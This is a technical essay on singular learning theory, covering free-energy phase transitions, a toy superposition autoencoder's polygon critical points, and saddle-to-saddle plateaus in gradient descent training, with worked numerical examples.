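Watanabe proved the formula in his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, and Chen and colleagues use the version in his 2018 book, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*. The proof must account for the noise that the rough argument ignores. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), Watanabe writes the measured excess loss as the true excess loss K minus a random term of size about √(K/n). The settings that matter have K near 1/n, so both terms are of order 1 when multiplied by n. The noise therefore changes the constant in the formula but not the coefficient of log n.

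This step is hard near singularities because dividing the noise by √K gives 0/0 on the solution set. Resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that turns the loss into a product of powers, makes the division possible.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, and that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. Networks with ReLU units can violate the last assumption because the ReLU function has a corner. Chen and colleagues found that the loss of their small network isn't analytic at some of its critical points.

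The proof also needs a condition called relatively finite variance. Let f be the difference between the losses of w and w* on a single example. The average of f² must be at most a fixed multiple of the average of f, which is K. The condition holds if the model is regular or if it can represent the source of the data exactly. It can fail if the model is singular and cannot represent the source. For example, w might have the same average loss as w* but make different predictions, so that K is zero but the average of f² is not. Watanabe notes that the free energy can behave differently in such cases.

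This condition is harder to justify when comparing phases, which are regions of parameter space each dominated by one critical point or family of critical points. If phase β has a lower loss than phase α, no parameter setting in α can represent the source exactly, even if one in β does. The condition is then not guaranteed to hold in α if α is singular. Chen and colleagues assume it for every phase, so their comparison relies on an extra assumption about the phases that the posterior moves away from.

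### Two competing phases

The posterior moves from α to β when their free energies cross, which happens at the n that solves

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0.

Here ΔL is the loss of β minus the loss of α, Δλ is the same difference for λ, and Δc contains the remaining terms. Chen and colleagues treat Δc as constant, although it includes the slowly changing log log n terms.

With Δc = 0, the equation becomes

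n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL.

The left side is positive for every n above 1. If β has the lower loss, ΔL is negative, so the equation has a solution only if Δλ is positive. A phase with both lower loss and lower λ has lower free energy at every n, so there is no transition to it. A rise in λ at every Bayesian transition therefore wouldn't show that lower-loss solutions are always less degenerate, because transitions only occur between phases where the lower-loss one has the higher λ.

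In an invented example, α has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, and β has L = 0.05 and λ = 4. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, describes a simple landscape that would produce such values. The loss near each minimum is a sum of squares, and λ is half the number of squares. The loss would therefore rise in four directions around α and in eight around β, and would be flat in any others.

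The ratio −Δλ/ΔL is 40, so the critical n is about 215. The free energies in the table omit constants and log log terms.

| n | F(α) = 0.10n + 2 log n | F(β) = 0.05n + 4 log n | Posterior share of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.8 | 18.1 | 99.5% |
| 215 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 50% |
| 1000 | 113.8 | 77.6 | practically 0 |

The change is fast but not instantaneous. The share of α falls from about 90 per cent at n = 159 to about 10 per cent at n = 268. If both ΔL and Δλ were ten times larger, the crossing would still be at n = 215, but the same fall would take only about 11 examples.

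The crossing point also varies between datasets, because the posterior depends on the losses on the actual examples. Suppose the difference between the two solutions' losses on one example has a standard deviation of 0.3. The total difference over 215 examples then has a standard deviation of about 4.4, enough to move the crossing by roughly 100 examples in either direction.

Three or more phases can produce a sequence of transitions. If a third phase γ has L = 0.04 and λ = 5, the posterior moves from β to γ at about n = 647. Chen and colleagues show that, if constant terms are ignored, each transition in such a sequence must lower the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before. If γ instead had L = 0.02 and λ = 4.5, the posterior would move straight from α to γ at about n = 158, and β would never hold most of the posterior mass.

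### Equal losses

When two phases have the same loss, the nL terms cancel and the phase with the lower λ has the lower free energy. The posterior odds in its favor grow as n^|Δλ|, up to a constant factor.

Liam Carroll gives a one-parameter example in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. The excess loss is (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, with a uniform prior between −2 and 2. Both w = −1 and w = 1 fit perfectly, but the loss is quadratic around w = −1, so λ is ½ there, and quartic around w = 1, where λ is ¼. Approximating the posterior mass near each point gives odds in favour of w = 1 of about 9 to 1 at n = 100 and 29 to 1 at n = 10,000.

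This advantage is weak compared with the effect of a lower loss, which multiplies the odds by exp(n|ΔL|). Any fixed difference in loss therefore outweighs any difference in λ once n is large enough.

### Better predictions before the jump

The posterior can stay in a phase long after another phase has begun to predict better. Adding one example raises a phase's free energy by about L + λ/n, because log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n. This increase is also the expected loss on the next example when predictions are averaged over the posterior within the phase.

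In the invented example, the expected loss is 0.10 + 2/n for α and 0.05 + 4/n for β, and the two are equal at n = 40. At n = 100 they are 0.12 and 0.09, so β predicts better, but α still holds about 98 per cent of the posterior. This is because free energy adds up the losses on all the examples so far, and α's smaller losses on the first 40 examples keep its free energy lower until n = 215. Watanabe points out that, in general, the region with the lowest free energy need not be the one with the lowest error on new data.

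### What happens in a regular model

The posterior of a regular model approaches a normal distribution around the single best parameter setting, with no competing solutions. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. For the one-parameter network cx, with noise of variance 1 and inputs with an average square of 1, the posterior standard deviation of the slope c is about 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000. Watanabe describes this as a gradual increase in confidence.

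A regular model could still have several bowl-shaped minima with different losses. But if the model has d parameters, λ is d/2 at each minimum, so the log n terms cancel and only the constant terms can delay the move to the minimum with the lowest loss.

When λ = d/2, the first two terms of the free energy formula become the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between separate models. Carroll fits polynomials to 61 noisy points from a quadratic curve. The BIC is 63.09 for a straight line, 62.80 for a quadratic and 64.83 for a cubic. The cubic fits slightly better than the quadratic, but its extra parameter adds about 2.06 to the score. In a singular model, the same kind of comparison applies to regions of one parameter space. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection.

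### The prior and the constants

The prior mostly affects Δc. A normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ adds ‖w*‖²/(2σ²) to the free energy of a phase, so it penalises solutions with large weights. If ‖w*‖² is 4 higher for β than for α in the invented example, σ = 1 gives Δc = 2 and raises the critical n from 215 to 263, while σ = ½ gives Δc = 8 and raises it to about 400. If the prior favoured β strongly enough to bring Δc below −5.4, there would be no transition, because β would have the lower free energy at every n.

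For one pair of solutions in their network, Chen and colleagues calculate a critical n of 327 without the constants and 380 with them, but they include only the prior's contribution to the constants. The constant c in the volume law also differs between phases and can have a larger effect. Carroll considers a version of the one-parameter example in which the loss is slightly higher at w = 1 than at w = −1. If the difference is 0.01 and the shapes stay the same, the formula without constants predicts a move from w = 1 to w = −1 at about n = 120. Including the volume constants raises this to about 244, even though the prior is uniform.

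The log log term isn't always negligible either. At n = 1000, for a solution with λ = ½ and m = 2, such as the crossing in the network abx, it lowers the free energy by 1.9, while λ log n raises it by only 3.5.

Some priors change λ. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that λ is at least d/2 under this prior, which removes the advantage of degenerate solutions.

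### An asymptotic formula at finite n

This account's main weakness is that the formula describes the limit of infinite n, while the transitions happen at finite n. In the limit, the posterior lies entirely in the phases with the lowest loss. The formula doesn't guarantee that the remaining terms are small at n = 215 or any other particular n. Murfet says in the interview that unknown lower-order terms could in principle prevent the predicted transitions, even in toy systems. Large datasets don't solve this problem because, as Watanabe points out, even a huge dataset is far from infinite relative to a deep network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also calls the theory inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite n.

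The formula can fail when the volume shrinks at different rates at different scales. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the quadratic term dominates very close to w = 0, so λ is ½. But the quartic term dominates when the excess loss is well above 0.0001, so with far fewer than 10,000 examples, the free energy grows as ¼ log n, as if the minimum were singular.

The trade-off between loss and volume doesn't depend on λ being the right exponent. The rough derivation only needs V(1/n), the volume at the scale that n examples can resolve, and more of that volume can still offset a phase's higher loss. But if λ is the wrong exponent, the predicted critical n becomes unreliable, because the prediction replaces V(1/n) with a power of n. Chen and colleagues accept that theory alone may not show whether this replacement is accurate for a given model and range of n, so they test it by sampling the posterior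 directly.

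## What happens in a toy model of superposition?

To test the free energy formula, researchers need a network simple enough that they can calculate its losses and learning coefficients exactly. Chen and colleagues used one with 18 parameters, which compresses six numbers into two and is trained to recover the original six. At its main critical points, the weights form a regular polygon when plotted, so researchers can see from the plot which phase the network is in.

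### More features than dimensions

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, describe superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a smaller hidden layer:

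f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W compresses the input x, and its transpose Wᵀ expands the result back to full size. The vector b adds a bias to each output, and ReLU sets negative outputs to zero.

Chen and colleagues analysed a version with six input features and a two-dimensional hidden layer. Each input x has only one active feature, which is equally likely to be any of the six, and its value μ is uniformly random between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared distance between x and the output f(x).

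W has one column for each feature, and each column is an arrow in the plane. When feature i has the value μ, output j is

ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ).

Ideally this equals μ for feature i and 0 for the other five. The dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive if the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and negative beyond that.

Four arrows of length 1, each at a right angle to the next, reproduce four features perfectly when the biases are zero. If the first feature is 0.8, its output is 0.8. The two perpendicular arrows give 0, and the opposite arrow gives −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0. Errors would appear only if two opposite features were active at once, because they would partly cancel. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, the network would output 0.3 and 0. Such inputs never occur here, because the data are as sparse as possible.

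A linear network can't do this. *The Persian Rug* (2024), which studies a close relative of this autoencoder, notes that without the ReLU the error falls only in proportion to the number of hidden dimensions. With six features, two hidden dimensions and no biases, a linear network can remove a third of the error, while the four arrows remove two thirds.

### Polygons as critical points

The four arrows form a square, which Chen and colleagues call a 4-gon. They proved that the 4-gon and the regular 5-gon and 6-gon are critical points of the loss. Rotating a polygon or swapping its columns gives another critical point with the same loss, so each polygon represents a family of parameter settings.

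In the 5-gon, neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart and interfere with each other. The network limits the resulting errors with slightly longer arrows, of length 1.17, and biases of −0.28. A feature with value 1 then produces 1.09 at its own output, 0.14 at each of its two neighbours and 0 elsewhere. But the negative biases also make the network output zero for any feature with a value below about 0.21. In the 6-gon, the angle shrinks to 60 degrees and the errors grow. The neighbours' outputs reach 0.25, and the network outputs zero for values below about 0.35.

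A feature without its own corner can be either off or constant. It is off if its bias is negative and its arrow is so short that its output is always zero. This adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. It is constant if its arrow has zero length and its bias is exactly 1/12, so that the network always outputs the feature's average value. This adds slightly less, about 0.049. The sixth feature is off in a plain 5-gon and constant in a 5⁺-gon.

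| Critical point | λ | Loss L | Half the squared length of the parameter vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

The 6-gon has the lowest loss because its six moderate errors add up to less than the 5-gon's five small errors plus the error from the feature it leaves out.

The full catalogue for six features has 18 families of critical points. Fifteen of them are variants of the 4-gon, in which up to four corners are off and up to two of the remaining features are constant. In the most extreme variant, all six features are off, the network always outputs zero, and the loss is ⅓.

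### Counting free parameters

The learning coefficients (λ) in the table come from counting directions. If the loss rises quadratically in some directions and stays exactly flat in the others, λ is half the number in which it rises. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, so there are 18 directions in all.

At the 6-gon, only rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, since this preserves every dot product. The loss rises in the other 17 directions, so λ = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth feature is off, so its bias can take any negative value and its arrow can point in any direction as long as it stays short. That frees one bias and two weights, so the loss rises in only 14 directions and λ = 7.

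Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon therefore fixes three free parameters and raises λ by 3/2. Moving to the 5⁺-gon has the same effect, because a constant feature must have a bias of exactly 1/12 and an arrow of zero length.

This is the mildest form of degeneracy, where there are flat directions but sets of solutions do not cross. The rank of the Hessian would give the same three values of λ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler mathematics than Watanabe's is enough to derive the free energy formula at such points. Comparing the 5-gon and the 6-gon can therefore test the trade-off between loss and volume, but not the theory's harder claims about singularities at such crossings.

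At the 4-gons, the second derivatives of the loss depend on the direction of approach, so there is no single Hessian. For six features, Chen and colleagues had only sampling estimates of λ there.

### The predicted transition

The table contains everything needed to predict when the posterior should move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. The loss falls by 0.02055 and λ rises by 1.5. The prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adds 2.7535 to the free energy of the 6-gon relative to the 5-gon. The two free energies are equal when

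−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.7535 = 0,

which gives n = 601. Without the prior's contribution, the answer would be about 445.

The predicted change is fairly gradual. If only these two phases mattered, the 5-gon's share of the posterior would fall from 90 per cent at about n = 477 to 10 per cent at about n = 721.

The formula also predicts that the 5⁺-gon never holds most of the posterior. It has a lower loss than the 5-gon, but its higher λ keeps its free energy above the 5-gon's until n is about 1,600. The 6-gon, which has the same λ as the 5⁺-gon and a lower loss, holds most of the posterior long before then.

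To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly for a range of n. They generated ten datasets for each n, ran six random walks per dataset from random starting points, and kept 3,000 samples per dataset. They sorted the samples into phases by counting the corners of the shape that the arrows span and the number of positive biases. Since a sample can have five corners without being close to a regular 5-gon, they also grouped similar samples into clusters and inspected examples from each.

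The dominant phase changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. At n = 1,000 most samples were 6-gons, with a smaller cluster of 5-gons and a few 5⁺-gons. Below n = 400 the comparison is unreliable because many samples lie far from any critical point and other variants of the 4-gon begin to appear.

They repeated the test with fewer features. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss, and it dominated at every n, as predicted. With five, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. The 4⁺-gon, a 4-gon whose fifth feature is constant, never dominated, although it has a lower loss than the plain 4-gon. A theory based on loss alone would rank the 4⁺-gon above the plain 4-gon.

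The method also becomes unreliable when n is too large. At n = 4,000, most of the random walks started in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left it, and only one of them found the 6-gon. The measured share of each phase therefore reflected where the walks had started rather than the posterior.

### A missing factor of ½

The close match between 601 and the observed range depends on a detail that the published formulas leave unclear. The likelihood in the paper is proportional to

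exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²),

so the negative log-likelihood of an example is half its squared error. The free energy formula needs the average of this quantity. The losses in the table are averages of the full squared error, without the ½.

Restoring the factor of ½ halves the difference in loss and moves the predicted transition from 601 to about 1,317. The paper states that the sampler used the likelihood as printed, in which case the transition came at about half the predicted n. The constants omitted from the calculation could explain this gap, but only if they lowered Δc from 2.75 to about −3. If the sampler instead used the squared error without the ½, the prediction and the observation agree as reported. This seems more likely because it doesn't require such a coincidence, but the printed formulas aren't enough to confirm it.

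Even on that reading, the close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the volume constants and each change of 1 in Δc moves the predicted transition by about 55 examples. The order of the two phases is more certain than the number 601, since the 6-gon replaces the 5-gon with or without the ½.

### Training with gradient descent

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD on a fixed dataset of 1,000 examples. In the first set of experiments, each run started at one of the 4-gons with a little random noise added to the parameters. They chose these starting points so that the runs would pass through critical points with high loss, where transitions are easier to observe. Each run made 4,500 passes through the data in batches of 20.

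Most runs had no transition. The paper presents seven runs, out of 30 random seeds, as the only ones that did. Its main example appears to be an additional run, which would make eight if it came from the same 30 seeds.

That run had three plateaus. At each drop, one constant feature acquired an arrow of its own and became a new corner.

| Plateau | Features with a working corner | Constant | Off | Loss | Estimated λ |
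|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.153 | 4.1 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.104 | 5.8 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.069 | 7.7 |

The table shows losses and estimates for the critical points themselves. Chen and colleagues also estimated λ throughout the run with fixed sampling settings, and the estimate jumped each time the loss dropped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The estimates are somewhat too high where exact values exist. For example, the estimate is 7.7 for the 5-gon, where the true value is 7, and 9.0 for the 6-gon, where it is 8.5.

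The second set of experiments had 400 runs that started from random samples of the posterior at n = 100. These runs also settled on plateaus, at losses that match the catalogue of critical points. This is better evidence than the first set, because a run that starts next to a 4-gon is bound to begin on that 4-gon's plateau. The paper doesn't report how many transitions occurred in the 400 runs. Some estimates of λ were negative, but the ranking of the points was still correct.

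The opposing staircases in loss and λ are weak evidence about SGD. Training lowers the loss by design, and in this network a lower loss almost always comes with a higher λ. If all 18 critical points are sorted from highest to lowest loss, the estimated λ rises at 15 of the 17 steps. One of the two exceptions is the step from the 5⁺-gon to the 6-gon, where the exact values of λ are equal. Turning a feature off raises the loss and frees parameters, so nearly any route to lower loss also raises λ. Chen and colleagues take the pattern as support for their conjecture that SGD's transitions have Bayesian counterparts, but a training method with no preference for degenerate solutions would produce the same pattern here.

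### Why SGD missed the 6-gon

None of the runs moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this is the clearest transition in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that a barrier may separate the two regions, or that SGD could make the move but with a very low probability at each step.

The network's formula suggests a more specific obstacle, because a feature that is off outputs zero for every training example, even if its bias changes slightly. The gradient for that bias is therefore exactly zero, so SGD doesn't adjust it to switch the feature back on. In every run the paper plots individually, the number of features that are off stays the same from one plateau to the next. If that number stays fixed, a run that starts with one feature off can reach the 5-gon but not the 6-gon.

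A run with no features off could still reach the 5⁺-gon, but it would probably stop there. The 5⁺-gon is a local minimum where the loss rises in every direction except rotation, so a run can't leave without its loss first increasing. The random walks that got stuck at n = 4,000 are consistent with this.

Chen and colleagues report that SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which doesn't fit this account because it requires a feature that is off to come back on. None of the individually plotted runs is labeled with this transition, so it is hard to tell how it happened.

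In Bayesian learning, the freedom of the sixth feature gives the 5-gon extra volume, so the posterior favours it when data are scarce. Under SGD, the same flatness removes the gradient that could move the network out of the 5-gon, however many steps it takes.

### Beyond two dimensions

The polygons depend on the hidden layer having two dimensions, and even then they don't exist for every number of features. Chen and colleagues found regular polygons that use every feature when there are five to eight features. For larger numbers up to 203 that aren't multiples of four, the equations for such a polygon had no solution. They also don't claim to have found every critical point for six features, so some samples or plateaus could belong to phases they didn't catalogue.

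The data is also restricted to exactly one active feature per input, so two features never interfere by being active together, and the loss has a simple closed formula. *The Persian Rug* allows several features to be active at once and uses separate matrices for compression and reconstruction. But it studies models trained to completion, so it doesn't test whether they pass through a similar series of plateaus.

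*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) returns to the original autoencoder and classifies its best solutions by how many features they represent. There is no superposition if a solution represents no more features than there are hidden dimensions. If it represents more, the representation is partial when some features are missing and full when it includes every feature. The 5-gon is a partial representation and the 6-gon a full one. These phases depend on the properties of the data and the width of the hidden layer, so they differ from stages of a single training run.

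In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained larger versions of the model with many features and tracked what fraction of a hidden dimension each feature occupied. In one network, all the features ended up in opposite pairs that shared a dimension. During training, individual features jumped between different fractions and sometimes swapped places. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps, each too small to see in the total. If so, a network could go through a long series of transitions without a visible plateau in its loss curve.

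## Why does gradient descent stall and then drop?

In the superposition model, the weights stay near one polygon before moving to another. Saddle points can explain these plateaus without Bayesian theory. The gradient near a saddle is small, so the parameters move away slowly at first. The gradient grows as they move, and eventually the loss drops. In simple networks, one can calculate how long this takes.

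### Leaving a saddle

The network abx, trained to match the line y = sx with s positive, has a saddle at a = b = 0. With a very small learning rate, gradient descent follows a smooth path called gradient flow:

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

Near the origin the product ab is negligible, so the sum a + b grows in proportion to exp(st) and the difference a − b shrinks in proportion to exp(−st). The parameters therefore leave the saddle with a and b nearly equal. If the sum starts at a small value δ, it reaches a fixed size R after a time of about

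(1/s) log(R/δ).

The escape time grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the starting distance from the saddle. If s is the size of the negative curvature at the saddle, starting ten times closer adds 2.3/s to the escape time, regardless of the original distance. Stronger negative curvature therefore makes the plateau shorter.

If a = −b exactly, a + b stays at zero and the parameters converge to the saddle. Random starting values almost never satisfy a = −b exactly, but they can come close. With s = 1, a = 1 and b = −0.9999, the loss first falls from 2 to about 0.5, stalls near the saddle, and then falls to zero. A run can therefore have a plateau without starting near a critical point.

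### Two features, two drops

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed in 2014 that a larger deep linear network, such as f(x) = W₂W₁x with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, can behave like several copies of abx. A linear target splits into separate directions, each of which takes one combination of the inputs, multiplies it by a strength s and sends it to one combination of the outputs. These strengths are the singular values of the target's matrix. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the initial weights line up with these directions, the network learns each direction independently.

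Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has to return 3x₁ and x₂. The strengths are 3 and 1. If a = b in each direction at the start, they stay equal, and the learned strength u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it nears a limit. Starting from u₀, the learned strength reaches half of its final value at

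t = log(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

For u₀ = 0.0001, this gives t ≈ 1.72 for s = 3 and t ≈ 4.61 for s = 1.

| Time | Learned strength, target 3 | Learned strength, target 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0007 | 4.88 |
| 1.72 | 1.51 | 0.003 | 1.61 |
| 2.5 | 2.97 | 0.015 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 4.61 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

The loss drops twice, with a plateau near 0.5 in between. The second direction grows exponentially throughout that plateau, but it starts so small that the growth barely affects the loss.

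Once a drop begins, its length doesn't depend on the size of the initial weights. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the final strength takes about 2.2/s, which is 0.73 for the first direction and 2.2 for the second. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateaus but not the drops. With u₀ = 0.00000001, the half-way times become 3.25 and 9.21, and the same two drops look more abrupt on a plot of the whole run. If the two strengths were equal, there would be only one drop.

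### From saddle to saddle

Between the two drops, the network is near a second saddle, where it returns 3x₁ correctly and gives zero for the other output. Arthur Jacot and colleagues described this pattern in deep linear networks in 2021 and called it saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Training from very small weights begins near the saddle at the origin and then passes near a series of others. The matrix the network computes has a higher rank at each saddle than at the one before, meaning that the network has learned more independent directions.

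The worked example assumes that the weights start lined up with the target's directions. Random weights don't, but Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show how they come to line up in a two-layer network. Near the origin, the weights grow as exp(s₁t) along the strongest direction and as exp(s₂t) along the next. If they start at a size of about ε, then by the time the strongest component reaches a size of about 1, the next is only about

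ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

With strengths of 3 and 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.05. The weight matrices therefore have approximately rank one, although they could have a higher rank. Near the next saddle, the directions that the network hasn't learned yet compete in the same way. If several directions tie for the greatest strength, the network learns them together and the rank jumps by more than one.

### Duplicated and inactive neurons

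Nonlinear networks have similar saddles because a large network contains smaller networks. In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed how to construct these saddles from a network with one hidden layer at a critical point of its loss. They replace one hidden neuron, which has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, with two copies. Both copies keep the incoming weights w, and their outgoing weights are γa and (1 − γ)a. The network's output is the same for every value of γ.

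The gradient also remains zero. Both copies produce the same output, so the derivative for each outgoing weight equals the original one, which was zero. The derivatives for the incoming weights equal the original ones multiplied by γ or 1 − γ, so they are zero too. A critical point of the smaller network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one, all with the same loss.

These lines usually consist of saddles. However, in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) restate Fukumizu and Amari's result that part of the line consists of local minima if the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix computed at the original critical point all have the same sign. Training can stop for good at these minima. Martinelli and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden neurons and no biases on a function of two inputs. Between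 10 and 30 per cent of the runs ended on such a stretch of minima, with at least two neurons sharing the same incoming weights. Adding biases removed nearly all of these stretches.

Martinelli and colleagues also found flat regions, or channels, that contain no critical point. In these channels, the incoming weights of two neurons become more and more alike while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the run seems to have reached an ordinary flat minimum. Training from random starting weights led to these channels with substantial probability on every dataset tested. A flat loss curve therefore does not show that a network is near a saddle.

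A neuron can also be inactive because its incoming and outgoing weights are both zero. If its activation function is zero at zero, the neuron contributes nothing to the output and receives no gradient. If the weights are small but nonzero, they behave like a and b near the origin of abx, where increasing either one increases the gradient of the other. The neuron can therefore stay almost inactive for a long time before its effect on the output grows quickly. The switched-off feature in the 5-gon differs because its gradient is exactly zero throughout a region, so nothing starts its growth.

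Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied saddles with inactive neurons in homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Kumar and Haupt proved that gradient flow starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, during which the small weights stay small but their relative sizes settle into a fixed pattern. In their experiments, gradient descent then left the saddle and approached another. The neurons that had remained inactive at the first saddle stayed inactive until gradient descent reached the second, though Kumar and Haupt could not prove that this happens.

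### Neurons, kernels and attention heads

Zhang and colleagues extend the construction to any layer that sums the outputs of interchangeable units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a kernel in a convolutional network (a small filter that the network applies across an image), or an attention head. They prove that every critical point of a narrow network of this kind yields critical points in a wider one.

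They also prove that some simple arrangements of weights persist during training. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. These arrangements form invariant manifolds, which are sets of parameters that gradient flow can't leave.

These two facts give a possible route from saddle to saddle. At a saddle where the network uses h effective units, a suitable small perturbation can make one more unit effective. The parameters then move within the manifold for h + 1 effective units until they approach a critical point there, which is usually the next saddle. By this measure, a solution is simple if it needs few effective units, which means low rank for linear networks and few kinks in the function for ReLU networks.

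Such routes can exist without training following them, so Zhang and colleagues analysed training in two kinds of two-layer network. In the linear kind, the competition is between directions, as described above, and the data determine how fast each one grows. In the other kind, the signal from each unit depends on a product of two of its incoming weights. One example is linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer that omits the usual normalisation of the attention weights. In these networks the competition is between units, and the starting weights determine which one wins.

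Under the equation dv/dt = v², a small lead grows into a large one. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.009, the larger one reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller one is still at 0.08, so a lead of about 11 per cent has become a factor of 12. If both start ten times smaller, the final factor is about 112. Under dv/dt = v, which resembles the linear case, the lead would stay at 11 per cent.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations:

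- Adding units had little effect on the plateaus of linear networks. It shortened them in linear self-attention, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more of them.
- Making all the strengths in the data equal removed every plateau in the linear network except the first. In linear self-attention, the plateaus became shorter but didn't disappear.

These results are good evidence that plateaus have two separate causes, because the same change to the data or the width had different effects in the two networks.

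Training can plateau even when the initial weights are large, provided they are close to an invariant manifold. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights of low rank plus a small disturbance, the loss fell immediately and only later reached plateaus. Large random weights are usually far from any invariant manifold, and increasing the scale of random initial weights gradually shortened the plateaus.

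Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks don't generally move from saddle to saddle. A tanh unit is almost linear when its input is small, so a tanh network with small weights also starts by developing weights of rank one. But two tanh units with proportional incoming weights usually can't be merged into one, because tanh(2x) isn't 2 tanh(x), so nothing keeps the network close to a solution with one effective unit.

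### Waiting times in deeper networks

The logarithmic escape time depends on negative curvature at the saddle, and a product of three weights is enough to remove that curvature. For the network abcx, the loss near the origin is approximately s²/2 − s·abc, so all the second derivatives at the origin are zero. The loss still falls in some directions, but only as the cube of the distance, so escape takes much longer.

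Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, first consider a chain of single weights in which the first r layers start at a small value ε and the others at about 1. If the small weights all have the same value w, it grows approximately as

dw/dt = Γw^(r−1),

where Γ measures the correlation between the input and the target, and the product of the larger weights is 1. The table gives the time w takes to reach 0.1 when Γ = 1.

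| Number of small layers r | Starting from ε = 0.01 | Starting from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

With one small layer, the starting value hardly affects the time. With two, the time is logarithmic in 1/ε, and with r ≥ 3 small layers, it grows as ε^(−(r−2)). Jacot and colleagues had found the same logarithmic and power-law times for deep linear networks in which every layer starts small.

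Rawal and DeWeese prove that these rates also hold for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, that pass through the origin with a positive slope. The rates depend on how many layers start small, not on the total number of layers. A ten-layer network with two small layers therefore has a logarithmic delay, while a three-layer network with three small layers has a power-law delay. Width, extra depth and the choice of activation function affect only the constant factor.

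The proof relies on a balance between layers. In abx, the difference a² − b² never changes under gradient flow, because a² and b² grow at the same rate. Deep linear networks have the same property for the squared sizes of neighbouring weight matrices. A nonlinear activation function σ breaks the balance by an amount that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit. This quantity is very small near the origin (about −0.0007 for tanh at z = 0.1), so the layers grow almost together until the network escapes, and a single equation like the one above describes their growth.

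For general inputs x and a target y, Γ is the length of the average of the vector yx. If the target depends on several features of the input, their contributions to this vector can reinforce or cancel each other. For instance, the sum of two equally strong features is 1.73 times as long when they point 60 degrees apart as when they point 120 degrees apart. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the escape therefore takes 1.73 times as long at 120 degrees as at 60. Rawal and DeWeese compared Γ with simpler measures in 18 conditions. Predictions based on Γ had an average error of less than 1 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for predictions that added up the strengths without regard to direction. Rawal and DeWeese also predicted escape times closely on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, after using one measurement to fix the constant.

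The theorem covers only the first escape, and only networks with a single output. In such a network, gradient descent has only one vector of correlations to follow, so all the features of the target emerge together in a fixed mixture. The two separate drops in the worked example required two outputs. Later plateaus are possible with one output, but the theory doesn't describe them.

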